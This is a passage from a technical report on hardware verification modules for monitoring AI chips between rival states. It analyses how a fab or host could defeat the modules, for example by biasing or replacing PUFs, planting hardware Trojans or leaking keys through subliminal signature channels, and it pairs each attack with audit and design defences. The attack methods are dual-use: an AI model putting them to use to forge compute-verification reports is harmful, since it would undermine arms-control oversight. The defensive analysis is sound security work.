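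Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel treats such physical attacks as outside what its enclaves protect against. That is reasonable if a trusted cloud company guards the servers, but when a state hosts a verification module, the state itself has physical access. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

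Even a perfect PUF would not have stopped these attacks. The researchers recovered the key when the processor used it, so it didn't matter how the key had been generated or where it was stored.

A verification module should therefore keep its private keys, and every intermediate value it computes while signing, in memory on the chip. In a design like Sanctum, this includes the second key, which is the same every time the chip starts the same software. An attacker who steals it once can forge reports from that software until the parties revoke the key.

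Some operators now try to verify that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. Neither helps much between rival states, because the module has to work in a building owned by the state under suspicion.

### Masking, redundancy and the decoder

Bellemare proposes combining PUFs with masking and redundancy to protect the computation. To mask a secret bit x, the chip picks a random bit r and stores r and x ⊕ r in place of x. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is, so someone who probes only one of them learns nothing about x. The chip then computes on the two parts separately, so it never handles x directly. Splitting each bit into more parts forces the attacker to measure more places together, but needs a larger and slower circuit.

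Masking cannot protect the PUF cells themselves. An SRAM cell settles to its raw value before the chip can combine it with anything random, so an attacker can still read the secret by aiming a laser at the memory.

Redundancy protects against attackers who disturb the chip, for example with a sudden change in voltage, because the chip repeats an important step and stops if the results differ. Petrie and Aarne describe this as a common defence. It does not protect against an attacker who only measures the chip's signals, and careless duplication gives that attacker more signals to measure.

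A chip can also hide its codeword from someone measuring the decoder. With a linear code, the XOR of two codewords is another codeword, so the chip can add a random codeword before decoding and remove it afterwards. In the earlier example with the five-bit repetition code, the decoder received 11011 and chose 11111. If the chip first adds 11111, the decoder receives 00100 and chooses 00000, and adding 11111 again gives the correct codeword. Someone measuring the decoder then learns only a random codeword and the position of the error. The steps after decoding need masking too, or they will leak the secret.

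The decoder also needs protection against timing attacks, which exploit its running time. *Timing Attack Resilient Decoding Algorithms for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2016) proposes decoding methods designed to resist them, including some for Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in groups of bits. The paper doesn't cover attacks that measure power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, so a verification module would need other protection against those.

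These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Bellemare notes that the secure processors in some smartphones were designed to resist side channels and deliberate faults, and that researchers have attacked them anyway.

### An enclosure that is also the PUF

If the PUF covers the whole module, an attacker has to damage it to reach anything inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and deriving the key from the mesh's electrical properties. A hole in the wall would change those properties, and the module could no longer reconstruct its key. Unlike an alarm, this needs no battery, because the damage is still there when the module next starts.

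The designer still has to decide how much change to tolerate. The electrical properties of a mesh vary with temperature and age, so the key needs error correction. Suppose a mesh gives 255 bits and the code corrects up to 18 errors. If heat normally causes ten errors and a hole adds five more, the code corrects all fifteen and the key survives. The mesh must be fine enough that the smallest hole useful to an attacker causes more errors than the code can correct, yet stable enough for the module to survive years in a hot server.

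Petrie and Aarne also describe two limits of such an enclosure. Generating the key from the PUF might take seconds, and some attacks are faster. If the module checks its enclosure only when it starts, an attacker could break in while it is running and read the key from a register. The module therefore also needs active sensors that respond within milliseconds, and these need a battery to work when the power is off. Alternatively, the designer could place the wires and registers so that nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF.

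The other limit applies to enclosures meant to disable an AI chip after tampering. Losing a key disables the chip only if the chip needs data that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. But an attacker needs only one decrypted copy of that firmware to run every chip of the same type, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Such a leak matters less for a module that only signs reports, because the module can't produce a valid report without its key.

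The products already on sale rely on active sensing. Petrie and Aarne count four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. The manufacturers of the four devices publish little about how the protection works, which makes the lack of public breaks hard to interpret and would be a problem for states that want to inspect the design. In another prototype, sensors measure how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, but its builders have tested it only against metal probes.

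An AI server also needs cooling. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so an enclosure around the whole accelerator has to let air, liquid or heat through without letting tools in. An enclosure around a small verification module avoids most of this problem but leaves the module's connection to the accelerator outside the protected area.

Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The cost matters because each module has its own key, so an attacker who wants to falsify reports from a thousand modules has to extract a thousand keys.

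The parties can also make key extraction harder to hide. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any device that goes silent. Thinning a chip and scanning it with a laser would take a module out of service for much longer than a normal restart. The parties could agree to suspend the key of any module that stays silent too long, and to accept the key again only after both sides have examined the module.

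## How far a fab could bias the output

A module's host can only work on a finished chip, but the fab can alter the chip while making it. The fab could build the designer's PUF, with real cells and real random mismatches, but add an offset to each cell that biases its bit towards a value the fab has chosen.

In the earlier model of an SRAM cell, an offset of 0.09 standard deviations of the mismatch makes the fab's chosen value appear 53.6% of the time. That bias cut the guarantee for the 1,275-cell key to about 3 bits. An offset of 1.3 standard deviations raises the frequency to 90%. The decoder can then recover the key from the fab's list of chosen values because the list is close enough to the true reading, as with the string of ones in the earlier example.

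### Where an offset could come from

A photomask is the plate whose pattern the fab prints onto the wafer with light. (It is unrelated to the masks that mark unstable cells.) If the fab redraws one gate in a cell slightly longer on the photomask, it weakens one of that cell's two inverters on every chip printed with it. The fab can weaken the left inverter in some cells and the right one in others.

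Photomasks also determine which transistors receive which dopants. Changing the dose for the whole wafer affects both inverters of a cell and largely cancels out, so to bias a cell, the fab has to dope its two inverters differently. Chip makers already use transistors with different thresholds. On the 65 nm test chip of Abideen and colleagues, the faster memories used standard-threshold cells and the slower ones used high-threshold cells. If a fab made one transistor in a cell the wrong type, the offset could be large, and the wiring would still match the design, as with the dopant Trojan.

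The fab could also add resistance to one of the supply wires. Such resistance is the likely cause of the accidental stripes in some FinFET memories. Because a slow rise in supply voltage seems to hide this kind of bias, auditors should test chips under the module's actual startup conditions.

Finally, the fab can heat a finished chip or apply a high voltage to it, which changes the transistors themselves.

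| Method | Same on all chips? | Can it differ between cells? | Can the fab choose it for each chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate shapes on the photomask | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doping | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supply wiring | Yes, but its strength depends on temperature and the power supply | Yes, usually in stripes, because many cells share a wire | No |
| Stress after manufacture | Only if the fab treats all chips alike | Yes, if the fab can write to the memory | Yes |

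### What a comparison of chips would reveal

Auditors can look for an offset by reading many chips and comparing the average with its expected value. The standard error is the typical amount by which such an average differs from its true value by chance. An average more than three standard errors from the expected value is unlikely to be due to chance.

If each of a chip's 1,275 cells has a 53.6% chance of producing a 1, the share of ones will average 3.6 percentage points above half. The standard error for one chip is 1.4 points, so an excess of that size is 2.6 standard errors, which is suspicious but inconclusive. Over 100 chips, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and the same excess is about 26 standard errors.

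A cleverer fab would make half the cells lean towards 0 and half towards 1, in a fixed pattern. The share of ones would still average 50%, but two chips would agree at a given position with probability 0.536² + 0.464², or 50.26%, compared with 50% for fair cells. One hundred chips form 4,950 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.02 points, so the 0.26-point excess is about 13 standard errors. With 25 chips, it would be about three.

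The auditors would detect a pattern long before they could identify it. With 100 chips, the standard error for any one cell is 5 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point lean. Abideen and colleagues found their stripes by checking each reading for regular repetition, which can work on a single chip. A fab can defeat that check with an irregular pattern, but the comparison between chips would still work.

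The more chips are tested, the less bias a fab could hide from this comparison. A lean of 51.7% produces an excess of three standard errors with 100 chips, and a lean of 50.5% does so with 1,000. If the true lean were no larger than these values, the general bound would guarantee about 68 bits in the first case and 111 in the second, compared with 131 for perfect cells. Testing 1,000 chips therefore restores most of the guarantee. These figures assume that cells are otherwise independent, and real memories would need somewhat larger samples.

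The comparison can't distinguish a deliberate pattern from an accidental one, but the designer can treat both as lost min-entropy and use more cells. A bias strong enough to give the fab the key directly would be obvious. If each cell took the fab's preferred value 90% of the time, two chips would agree in 82% of positions, which for a single pair is about 23 standard errors above the 50% expected without bias.

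The auditors need raw readings, which a finished module should never release. The special version of the chip described earlier, with an extra connection for reading the PUF, would help if it differed from the real one only in a metal layer. The fab could then print the transistors of both versions with the same photomasks, and any offset in gate shapes or doping would appear in both. But the fab could still treat the chips it sells differently, by changing their supply wiring or applying stress to them. The auditors could also pick finished modules at random and read their memory with a laser, as attackers have done on older chips. That sacrifices the modules and may be difficult on a modern process.

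### A different pattern on each chip

All of these tests fail if the fab can give each chip its own pattern. The fab could encrypt each chip's serial number with a secret key and bias each cell towards the corresponding bit of the result. The pattern looks random to anyone without the key. Even if every cell follows it exactly, about half the cells read one, and any two chips agree on about half their cells.

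| Bias in 100 chips | Share of ones | Agreement between chips |
|---|---|---|
| All cells give 1 with probability 53.6% | About 26 standard errors too high | About 13 standard errors too high |
| Fixed pattern, half towards 0 | Normal | About 13 standard errors too high |
| Separate secret pattern for each chip | Normal | Normal |

Hussain, Yellapantula and colleagues note in *BIST-PUF* that manufacturers use a single mask for mass production to keep costs down, which is why chips need some other source of identity. A photomask prints the same offsets every time, so to give a thousand chips a thousand different patterns with masks, the fab would need a thousand versions of at least one mask. Machines that draw directly on the wafer with an electron beam could avoid this, but they are too slow for ordinary mass production.

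The fab could partly get around this restriction. A photomask often holds several copies of a small chip, and the fab could give each copy a different pattern. If there are 20 copies and the auditors test five chips from each, a lean of 53.6% raises the average agreement over all pairs by only half a standard error. If they compare only chips from the same position on the photomask, the excess is 2.6 standard errors, or about 29 with 1,000 chips in total. The auditors should therefore record the position of each chip they test. A lean of 90% would still be obvious from any two chips with the same position.

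A separate pattern for each chip thus requires a step that treats chips individually, and the fab has such steps after printing.

### Baking a pattern into SRAM

A fab could use the ageing effect that leaves an inverted copy of stored data in SRAM. It would write the inverse of its chosen pattern into the memory, then run the chip hot, perhaps at a raised voltage, until the cells tend to power up in the chosen pattern. It could use a different pattern for every chip.

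Researchers have demonstrated the main parts of this for other purposes. *Invisible Bits* (2022) describes hiding messages in the start-up values of memory in commercial devices. The method can use over 90% of the memory's capacity, and the messages survived normal use and months on a shelf. The devices still worked, and in the experiments adversaries could not tell altered devices from unaltered ones. Virginia Tech's summary of the project, also titled *Invisible Bits*, suggests using the method to watermark devices after production, which is very close to what a dishonest fab would do.

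*UnTrustZone* describes an attack that recovers secrets from on-chip SRAM by speeding up its ageing, and reports recovering up to 98% of the stored data. *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays*, a 2026 thesis, found that ageing left an imprint of stored data in chips from several vendors and generations. The strength of the imprint depended on temperature, time and supply voltage.

None of these projects was meant to predict a PUF key. But a start-up reading that matched the fab's pattern in 90% of positions would be enough for the decoder in the earlier example, and 98% would leave a wide margin. An attack on a key looks like a small step from these demonstrations, because the fab already has ovens, testers and access to every chip.

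The attack depends on writing to the PUF memory. The fab can normally do this with ordinary SRAM, because production tests write patterns into every memory to find faulty cells. A designer can prevent this by letting only the chip's own random number generator write to the PUF cells. Baking the chip would then imprint values that the fab doesn't know. If the chip overwrites the cells with zeros, baking pushes them all towards 1, and this bias can be detected from the share of ones.

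The fab has to imprint its pattern before enrolment, because imprinting a new one afterwards changes about half the cells and the chip can no longer recover its key. Observers should therefore watch the chips from the last manufacturing step until enrolment.

PUFs based on broken oxide are simpler for the fab to bias. If the fab can put the high voltage on only one of the two transistors in a cell, it chooses the bit, and the PUF cell becomes an ordinary antifuse.

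### Two chips with one fingerprint

In February 2026, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented chips designed to share a fingerprint (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage*). One possible use, described in MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure*, is to let a sensor pill and a patch on the patient's skin recognise each other without a server that stores their secrets.

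The process has three stages:

1. The fab makes a pair of transistors on each side of the border between two neighbouring chips and connects the pairs with metal.
2. An LED shines on the wafer. Photodiodes on the chips turn the light into power for a circuit that stresses the transistors until one breaks down. The connection makes the transistors on the other chip break in a corresponding way.
3. The fab cuts the wafer between the pairs, and each chip keeps its half.

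*MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes* (Tidwell, 2026) reports measurements from 65 nm chips with 1,024 cells each. Twins gave opposite bits, and after one twin's bits were inverted, the two matched in 98.4% of positions on average. The bit error rate was 0.4%. Different dies differed in about half their bits, and the fingerprints passed a standard set of NIST randomness tests.

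Good scores in comparisons between chips don't rule out twins, which are chips whose PUFs give nearly the same reading. If a fab delivered one twin and kept the other, the delivered chip would look normal because auditors would not have its twin to compare it with. For a PUF of 1,275 cells, the twin's reading would contain only about 20 errors, which the error-correcting code removes easily. Even if both twins were among 100 tested chips, they would raise the average agreement by only half a standard error. Auditors should therefore also check the most similar pair, which in that case would stand out by more than 30 standard deviations.

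The work shows that a fab can make two PUFs match on purpose, but not that it can do so with an ordinary SRAM PUF, whose cells have no connection to the neighbouring chip. Lee and colleagues designed the circuit for sharing, and an inspector could look for its wires at the edge of the chip. The fab also didn't choose the bits, which still came from random breakdown. Ruonan Han, one of the senior researchers, spoke of creating shared keys in "trusted semiconductor foundries", whereas rival states would not trust each other's fabs.

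### Tests for faulty PUFs

Manufacturers need tests that catch accidental defects in PUFs, and some of these tests would also catch deliberate bias. In *APUF Faults*, Wei, Fox and colleagues simulated arbiter PUFs with 64 stages, in which 128 small delay differences determine every response. They distinguish photomask faults, which shift a delay difference on all chips, from process faults, which make a delay difference vary unusually widely between chips.

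A single photomask fault made chips more alike, but the share of ones stayed at 50% unless the fault was in the last stage. With a large enough fault, two chips differed in only about a quarter of their responses. Checking only an average can also miss a process fault, because the average difference between chips stayed at 50% even though some pairs became much more similar than others.

Their test examines one chip at a time. It takes random challenges that use a particular delay difference and splits them into two groups, according to whether that difference is added to or subtracted from the final sum. In a normal PUF, both groups give about the same share of ones. An abnormally large difference decides most races by itself, so one group gives mostly ones and the other mostly zeros.

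When up to four delay differences were at least ten times the normal size, the test found more than 97.5% of the bad PUFs. It also rejected 7% of good ones, though a stricter threshold reduced that to 0.1%. Faults were harder to find when they were smaller or more numerous, because they obscure one another. A fab could exploit this by shifting every delay a little. But when Wei and colleagues gave all 128 differences the same large shift, two chips differed in only about 5% of responses, so comparing chips would reveal such a shift even if the single-chip test might miss it.

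Hussain and colleagues put the tests on the chip. Their circuit sends random challenges to a strong PUF and runs seven simplified NIST tests on the responses. It also checks whether flipping one or more challenge bits changes the response unpredictably, and whether responses stay stable. On 12 programmable chips, between 96.6% and 100% of the test runs succeeded.

A built-in test can run throughout a module's life and doesn't have to release raw bits. It could detect an attacker heating the module to bias its PUF. But it measures only one chip, so it cannot find a pattern that all chips share, and if the fab replaced the PUF's output with an encrypted serial number, that would pass every test. The fab also builds the circuit that reports the result, so it could fake a pass.

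### "Manufacturer resistant"

The term "manufacturer resistant" comes from *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002), which applies it to a type of PUF if it is "technically impossible to produce two identical PUFs" of that type with a reasonable amount of resources. This definition concerns copying and doesn't guarantee secrecy. If every chip follows a fixed pattern in 90% of positions, two chips still differ in 18% of their bits, yet the fab can compute both keys.

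Gassend and colleagues distinguish the variation that comes from the masks, which a fab controls, from the random variation between chips. *Controlled Physical Random Functions and Applications*, a later paper by Gassend, van Dijk and colleagues, goes further and says that manufacturers cannot make two identical PUFs "even if they want to". It argues that manufacturers already try hard to reduce variation, which lowers yield and performance, and still fail. This is good evidence that a fab cannot remove the randomness, but a dishonest fab can leave it in place and add an offset that outweighs it.

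The broader claim Bellemare repeats, that the fab can neither predict nor control the variations, therefore doesn't hold on its own against a malicious fab. In the same paper, Bellemare rightly asks for microscope images of finished chips as well.

Armknecht, Maes and colleagues treat honest and malicious manufacturers separately in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*. An honest manufacturer makes every PUF with the same settings, while a malicious one may choose settings to produce a copy. For an honest manufacturer, they can calculate the risk of a copy. In their example of a 255-bit SRAM PUF, the chance that two chips differ in 50 bits or fewer is about 2.7 in a trillion. Even then, one chip would reproduce the other's output only 11% of the time.

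They give no such figure for a malicious manufacturer, because nobody can list everything it might do. They suggest judging a PUF by how much effort the best known attack takes, as cryptographers do with ciphers. By that standard, an SRAM PUF resists a fab that can change only the photomasks, provided the parties compare enough chips. It is much less resistant to a fab that can write to the PUF memory and heat each chip before enrolment.

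## Replacing the PUF and hiding circuits

A fab willing to change the design can leave the PUF's cells unused instead of biasing them and have the chip compute a false reading from a secret the fab knows.

### A reading that comes from a cipher

The false reading needs a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key with an input and gives bits that look random to anyone without the key. The AES cipher can serve as one. The fab could proceed as follows:

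1. It picks one secret key, K, and builds K and a small cipher circuit into every chip.
2. At each start, the circuit encrypts the chip's serial number together with the position of each PUF cell. From the result it gives the cell an imitation mismatch, m. These values follow a bell curve, like those of real cells.
3. The circuit adds fresh noise, e, from the chip's TRNG. It outputs 1 if m + e is above zero and 0 if it is below.
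4. The rest of the chip works as designed. It enrols the false reading, stores helper data and sends out a public key.
5. The fab computes every m from K and the serial number and writes down each cell's more likely value. It feeds this list and the public helper data to the decoder, which gives it the reading and therefore the private key.

The list contains a few errors because noise flipped some cells at enrolment. If the noise is a tenth as large as the typical mismatch, about 40 of 1,275 cells differ from the list. The code in the earlier example was designed for three times as many errors.

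The usual comparisons look normal, as they do when each chip has a separate secret pattern. The added noise also makes some cells unstable, and the fab can add stripes if genuine chips have them.

No known practical statistical test can expose the fab's knowledge. A test that could tell this keyed imitation from a random imitation, which gets its mismatches from truly random numbers, could also be used to attack the cipher. An attacker would take a source that is either AES output or random bits, build an imitation PUF around it, and run the test. Nobody has published a practical way to tell AES output from random bits, so any known practical test that catches the keyed imitation must also catch the random one. Such a test can detect that the chip's behaviour is physically wrong, but not that the fab can predict the bits.

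Auditors could look for such physical mistakes by heating the chip, raising its supply voltage more slowly, or baking a pattern into the memory, then checking whether the start-up values change. A fake would need sensors and a record of its own wear to respond correctly to all these tests. But the tests require raw readings, and outsiders see only the helper data, the public key and the signatures, so the fab could probably leave the noise out of the fake altogether.

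The attack has three requirements, none of them hard for a fab to meet. The chip must have room for the circuit, but a small cipher takes only about 2,000 logic gates, and a module that signs reports may already contain a suitable one.

The chip also needs a number of its own. Without one, every chip would compute the same reading and send out the same public key, which anyone comparing the tables of keys would notice. Most chips have a serial number they could use, but removing it wouldn't stop a fab that controls the whole key generator. The chip could instead pick a random number at enrolment and hide it in the helper data, which looks random anyway.

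Finally, K has to stay hidden. If a rival inspected one chip and extracted K, it could compute the private key of every module, just as the fab can. The fab could limit this risk by writing a different secret into each chip's fuses and keeping a list of them, but that amounts to key injection.

A few thousand extra gates are also easier to see under a microscope than the dopant changes that make a TRNG predictable, and inspection is much more likely than testing to expose the fab.

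### Bad PUFs and malicious PUFs

Rührmair and van Dijk introduced the term "bad PUF" in 2012 for hardware that looks like a PUF from outside but has hidden properties that allow cheating. Their main example, in *PUFs in Security Protocols*, is a bank card whose issuer replaces the PUF with a pseudorandom function. The issuer knows the seed, so it can compute every response without having the card. They call this a simulatable PUF.

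They also describe a challenge-logging PUF, which contains a genuine PUF and a hidden memory. It answers normally but records every challenge. When its maker enters a secret challenge, it outputs the record and then erases it. Other variants change their behaviour after a signal or use radio to transmit what they receive. The most extreme, the "Marionette PUF", sends each challenge to its maker and outputs whatever the maker sends back.

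Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues independently developed an equivalent model in *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2013), because an adversary may have some control over manufacturing. They let the adversary supply any device that accepts challenges and returns responses in the right format, provided the device cannot communicate with its maker after delivery.

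Both teams studied which cryptographic protocols remain secure against such devices. One protocol they considered is oblivious transfer, in which a sender has two secrets and a receiver gets one of them without the sender learning which. In a version by Brzuska and colleagues, the receiver records one challenge and its response, then gives the PUF to the sender. The sender later applies two challenges to the PUF, including the recorded one, and sends each secret XORed with the matching response. An honest receiver knows only one of the responses and can recover only one secret, but a receiver who supplied a simulatable PUF can compute both responses and recover both secrets.

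Van Dijk and Rührmair (2012), in *Physical Unclonable Functions in Cryptographic Protocols*, proved that no oblivious transfer protocol can be secure against bad PUFs if its security rests on PUFs alone. This holds even if the parties run the protocol only once and the genuine PUFs are perfectly random.

Ostrovsky and colleagues showed that adding ordinary cryptographic assumptions makes secure protocols possible again. The parties then rely only on PUFs they made themselves or got from somebody they trust. This principle is useful to rival states, but it doesn't cover a module whose only PUF came from a rival's fab.

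Even a protocol designed for malicious PUFs can fail. Rührmair and van Dijk broke a bit-commitment protocol by Ostrovsky and colleagues, which was meant to let someone fix a choice secretly and reveal it later. Their attack uses a fake PUF that XORs each challenge with a fixed number, so its maker can find a challenge that gives any desired response and reveal either choice.

Rührmair and van Dijk think that the obvious remedy, certifying PUFs, is currently infeasible. A list of known challenge-response pairs can identify a PUF but cannot rule out added hardware such as a logger. Opening the device destroys it and may still miss a well-disguised circuit. They add that a cheap way to verify that hardware is intact would also protect modules with ordinary stored keys, making PUFs unnecessary.

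That last point goes a little too far, because someone with a microscope could still read a stored key after the inspection. But they are right that, against a dishonest fab, the inspection provides the security and the PUF adds very little.

### Real PUFs inside false ones

A dishonest maker can also keep the real PUF and wrap another circuit around it. Rührmair's *On the Security of PUF Protocols under Bad PUFs and PUFs-inside-PUFs Attacks* considers an owner who recorded k challenge-response pairs from a PUF, gave it away, and checks it when it comes back. The wrapper passes the first k challenges to the real PUF and answers all later ones with a pseudorandom function. If the attacker knows k, the device passes the check every time.

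The trick can work even if the wrapper has no memory and so cannot count challenges. The wrapper uses a hash of each challenge to decide whether to send that challenge to the real PUF, which it does with probability k/(k + 1), where k is the number of test challenges. With 20 test challenges, the device passes all of them about 38% of the time. The chance that it passes and then answers the next challenge falsely is about 1.8%, which is far too high for a cryptographic protocol. Rührmair's defence is to mix the test challenges randomly with the ones in actual use, so that the device cannot treat them differently.

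An SRAM PUF has no such stream of challenges, but a wrapper could detect a test in other ways. For example, it could detect the extra connection on the auditors' special version of the chip, output the real start-up values there, and use the computed ones on every other chip. The auditors would then get convincing data about a PUF that the finished modules never use.

### Is key storage less exposed?

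Rührmair and van Dijk write that using PUFs to store keys inside a chip "appears less affected" than the advanced protocols. Some of their attacks become pointless. A logger has nothing to record if the PUF gives only one fixed reading, and nobody outside can query a PUF whose output stays in the chip.

Their reason for setting aside bad PUFs is weaker. They assume the manufacturer reads out the key during a secure set-up phase and later uses it to communicate with the chip. Users who accept this already trust the manufacturer with the key, so it learns nothing new from a bad PUF. Rührmair and van Dijk leave the exact relation between key storage and bad PUFs to later work.

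A verification module is meant to remove the need for that trust, so the reassurance doesn't apply to it. If anything, key storage makes replacement easier, because outsiders never see the PUF's responses. In a protocol with a strong PUF, they see many responses and have some chance of noticing a poor imitation.

### Trojans that wait

A hidden circuit, or Trojan, can also stay inactive until triggered. In *TroPUF*, Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) simulated such Trojans in four designs: a plain arbiter PUF, a feed-forward arbiter PUF, an XOR arbiter PUF, and a more complicated combination that, like the interpose PUF, also uses an inserted bit.

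They tried three triggers. One waits for three particular challenges in the right order, another counts how often somebody has used the PUF, and the last compares a hash of the challenge with a hidden value. Once active, the Trojan either fixes the output at a constant value or keeps repeating the first response it gave after the trigger. Marcarelli and Rezaei generated 50,000 challenge-response pairs for each configuration and trained logistic regression on them. These are the results for the plain arbiter PUF:

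| | No Trojan | Dormant Trojan | Triggered Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ones | 48.7% | 48.7% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Uniqueness | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.1% to 1.3% |
| Responses predicted correctly | 49.3% | 49.3% | 99.4% to 99.7% |

The Trojans also added a little logic and a few registers to the other three designs, and any change in estimated power consumption was again too small to distinguish from the error in the estimate.

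The match between clean and dormant designs is less impressive than it looks, because a Trojan that doesn't change the output until it is triggered will, almost by definition, give the same output as a clean design. The simulation also covered only the chip's logic, without the small physical delays that make an arbiter PUF work. The model could therefore predict only half the responses of the plain arbiter PUF, even though Rührmair and colleagues modelled such PUFs easily when they simulated the delays. Every design without an active Trojan was perfectly reliable, which means the simulation had no noise either, so it cannot be used to test Marcarelli and Rezaei's suggestion that a PUF's natural variability helps to hide a Trojan.

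The payloads are also crude. A constant output would give all the modules the same public key if it appeared before enrolment, and would stop them from producing their keys if it appeared afterwards. A fab that wanted to forge reports would do better to switch to a keyed imitation of the PUF before enrolment, which would keep the share of ones and the uniqueness normal even after the trigger.

Hidden triggers still matter for a verification module, because the module accepts a nonce from outside at every check. A fab working with the inspecting state could build in a trigger that responds to one 128-bit nonce. That nonce would look to the host like any other random number, and random testing would not find the trigger.

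Ghandali, Moos and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Side-Channel Hardware Trojan for Provably-Secure SCA-Protected Implementations*, because they manufactured their Trojan in 90 nm and 65 nm chips. The Trojan attacks masking, the defence that splits each secret bit into random parts. Their cipher uses three parts and adds the same correction term to two of them. This keeps the parts properly random, and the two copies of the term cancel in the result.

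The Trojan delays the signals that carry the correction terms. At normal clock speed they arrive in time, and the chip passes a laboratory's power measurements. At a somewhat higher speed the chip makes errors, and at a still higher speed both copies of the terms arrive too late. The encryption is correct again because the missing copies would have cancelled each other, but the parts are no longer random enough, so the power consumption reveals the key.

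The Trojan took up less than half a percent of the cipher's area. It would suit a host state that controls the fab, since the host can manipulate the module's clock. The Trojan would be harder to trigger this way if the module generated its own clock signal, though lowering the supply voltage can have the same effect.

### Leaking the key through signatures

A fab can leave the PUF genuine but alter the chip so that its reports later leak the key. As in the attack on server memory, anyone who learns the secret number k used in one ECDSA signature can compute the private key d. The chip should pick k at random, but the fab could make it compute k by encrypting h, the hash of the message, under a key that the fab knows. The fab would then need only one published report to compute h, then k, then d, and could confirm d by checking dG against the public key.

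The signature is valid and looks normal. Even someone who used d to work out k for every signature would see only random-looking numbers. The chip can mix a counter into the encryption so that signing the same message twice gives different signatures. The fab then has to try a few counter values.

As with the false PUF, an inspector who found the fab's key in one chip could use it against all the others. But here the fab has a way round the problem. It creates its own private number z and public point Z = zG, and puts only Z into the chips. The chip picks k₁ honestly for one signature and derives k₂, for the next signature, from the point k₁Z. Anyone who checks the first signature computes k₁G along the way. The fab multiplies this by z and gets

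z(k₁G) = k₁(zG) = k₁Z

It can now derive k₂ and use k₂ with the second signature to compute the private key. An inspector who finds Z learns that the chips leak their keys but cannot compute them.

Hidden messages in signatures have been a problem for arms control since the 1970s. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signatures could carry hidden information, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

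ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) says that the Soviets were to build the cryptographic module in each sealed sensor unit. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent. The plan ended because of its cost. Some details are uncertain, including whether Simmons remembered the right missile, but the case closely resembles using a verification module made in a rival's fab.

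*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that if every message has two valid encrypted forms, the sender's choice between them carries one secret bit. In a signature scheme related to ECDSA, the sender can use the hidden message as the random number that each signature requires, so each signature carries as many hidden bits as open ones. The receiver in that scheme already knows the signing key. A fab doesn't know the key, but it can make the chip send the key as the hidden message.

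The best demonstrations come from hardware wallets, small devices that sign cryptocurrency payments. A wallet derives all its keys from one secret seed. *Engineering a backdoored bitcoin wallet* (Scott and Andersen, 2024) describes a working wallet that leaks its entire 256-bit seed in ten valid ECDSA signatures. In a test on Bitcoin's public test network, the attacker needed only the published transactions and modest computing power. A firmware update can also install the backdoor after the wallet has generated its seed, so a dishonest designer could use the method without help from the fab.

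In the same month, someone posting as nick (2024) announced a faster method called Dark Skippy. The device uses disguised pieces of the seed as k. A 12-word seed contains 128 random bits, so two signatures can carry it, 64 bits each. Finding a 64-bit k from kG takes about 2³² steps, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for a normal k. The attacker then removes the disguise to recover the seed.

Sanctum's 128-bit secret s is the same size, so a hidden circuit with access to s could send it out in the same way.

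A chip can leak its key this way even if it has only a single bit of freedom in how it makes each signature. *Subversion resilient signatures* shows that a broad class of randomised schemes is vulnerable, and that users cannot detect the attack even if they know the signing key. It covers chips whether or not they keep track of how much of the key they have leaked. In a simple version, the chip signs the same message repeatedly until a keyed hash of a signature equals the next bit of the private key, which takes two attempts on average, and then releases that signature. A module that reports every hour would leak a 256-bit key in less than 11 days.

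The fab could attack even earlier, at enrolment, through the helper data. In the code-offset method, a tampered chip could derive the codeword C from its serial number and a key known to the fab, instead of picking it at random. The fab could then compute C and combine it with the public helper data to recover the whole PUF reading, and therefore the key, even if the PUF itself is perfect.

### Signatures that leave no choice

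Many signature schemes already avoid random numbers. Ed25519, which Sanctum uses, computes k by hashing a secret together with the message, and ECDSA has a similar variant. But someone checking the signature cannot tell whether the chip computed k this way, because the check succeeds for any k.

Someone who has the private key can recompute a deterministic signature and compare the two. Bitcoin Optech's *Exfiltration-resistant signing* lists a 2026 proposal, BIP461, that uses deterministic ECDSA to detect leaks this way. Wallet owners can do this because they are allowed to know their own seed, but nobody outside a verification module is allowed to know its key. *Non interactive anti-exfil (airgap compatible)*, a forum proposal, points out that deterministic signing doesn't protect against rare leaks. A chip that leaks in one signature out of 10,000 would probably pass the test, and one signature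 can be enough to reveal the key.

A safer choice is a unique signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature under a given public key. RSA has this property if the message is prepared without randomness. BLS, a scheme on special elliptic curves, also has it; its signature is d times a point computed from the message. BLS seems the better choice for a module, because the choice of primes can hide information in an RSA public key.

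*Subversion resilient signatures* proves that unique signatures resist every attack that users cannot detect. The proof does not cover detectable attacks, such as a chip outputting its private key in place of a signature when it receives a secret trigger. Each state should therefore check every signature before it leaves the building and block any that fail. The rest of the report also needs a fixed format, because a chip could hide bits in a timestamp or in the order of the entries.

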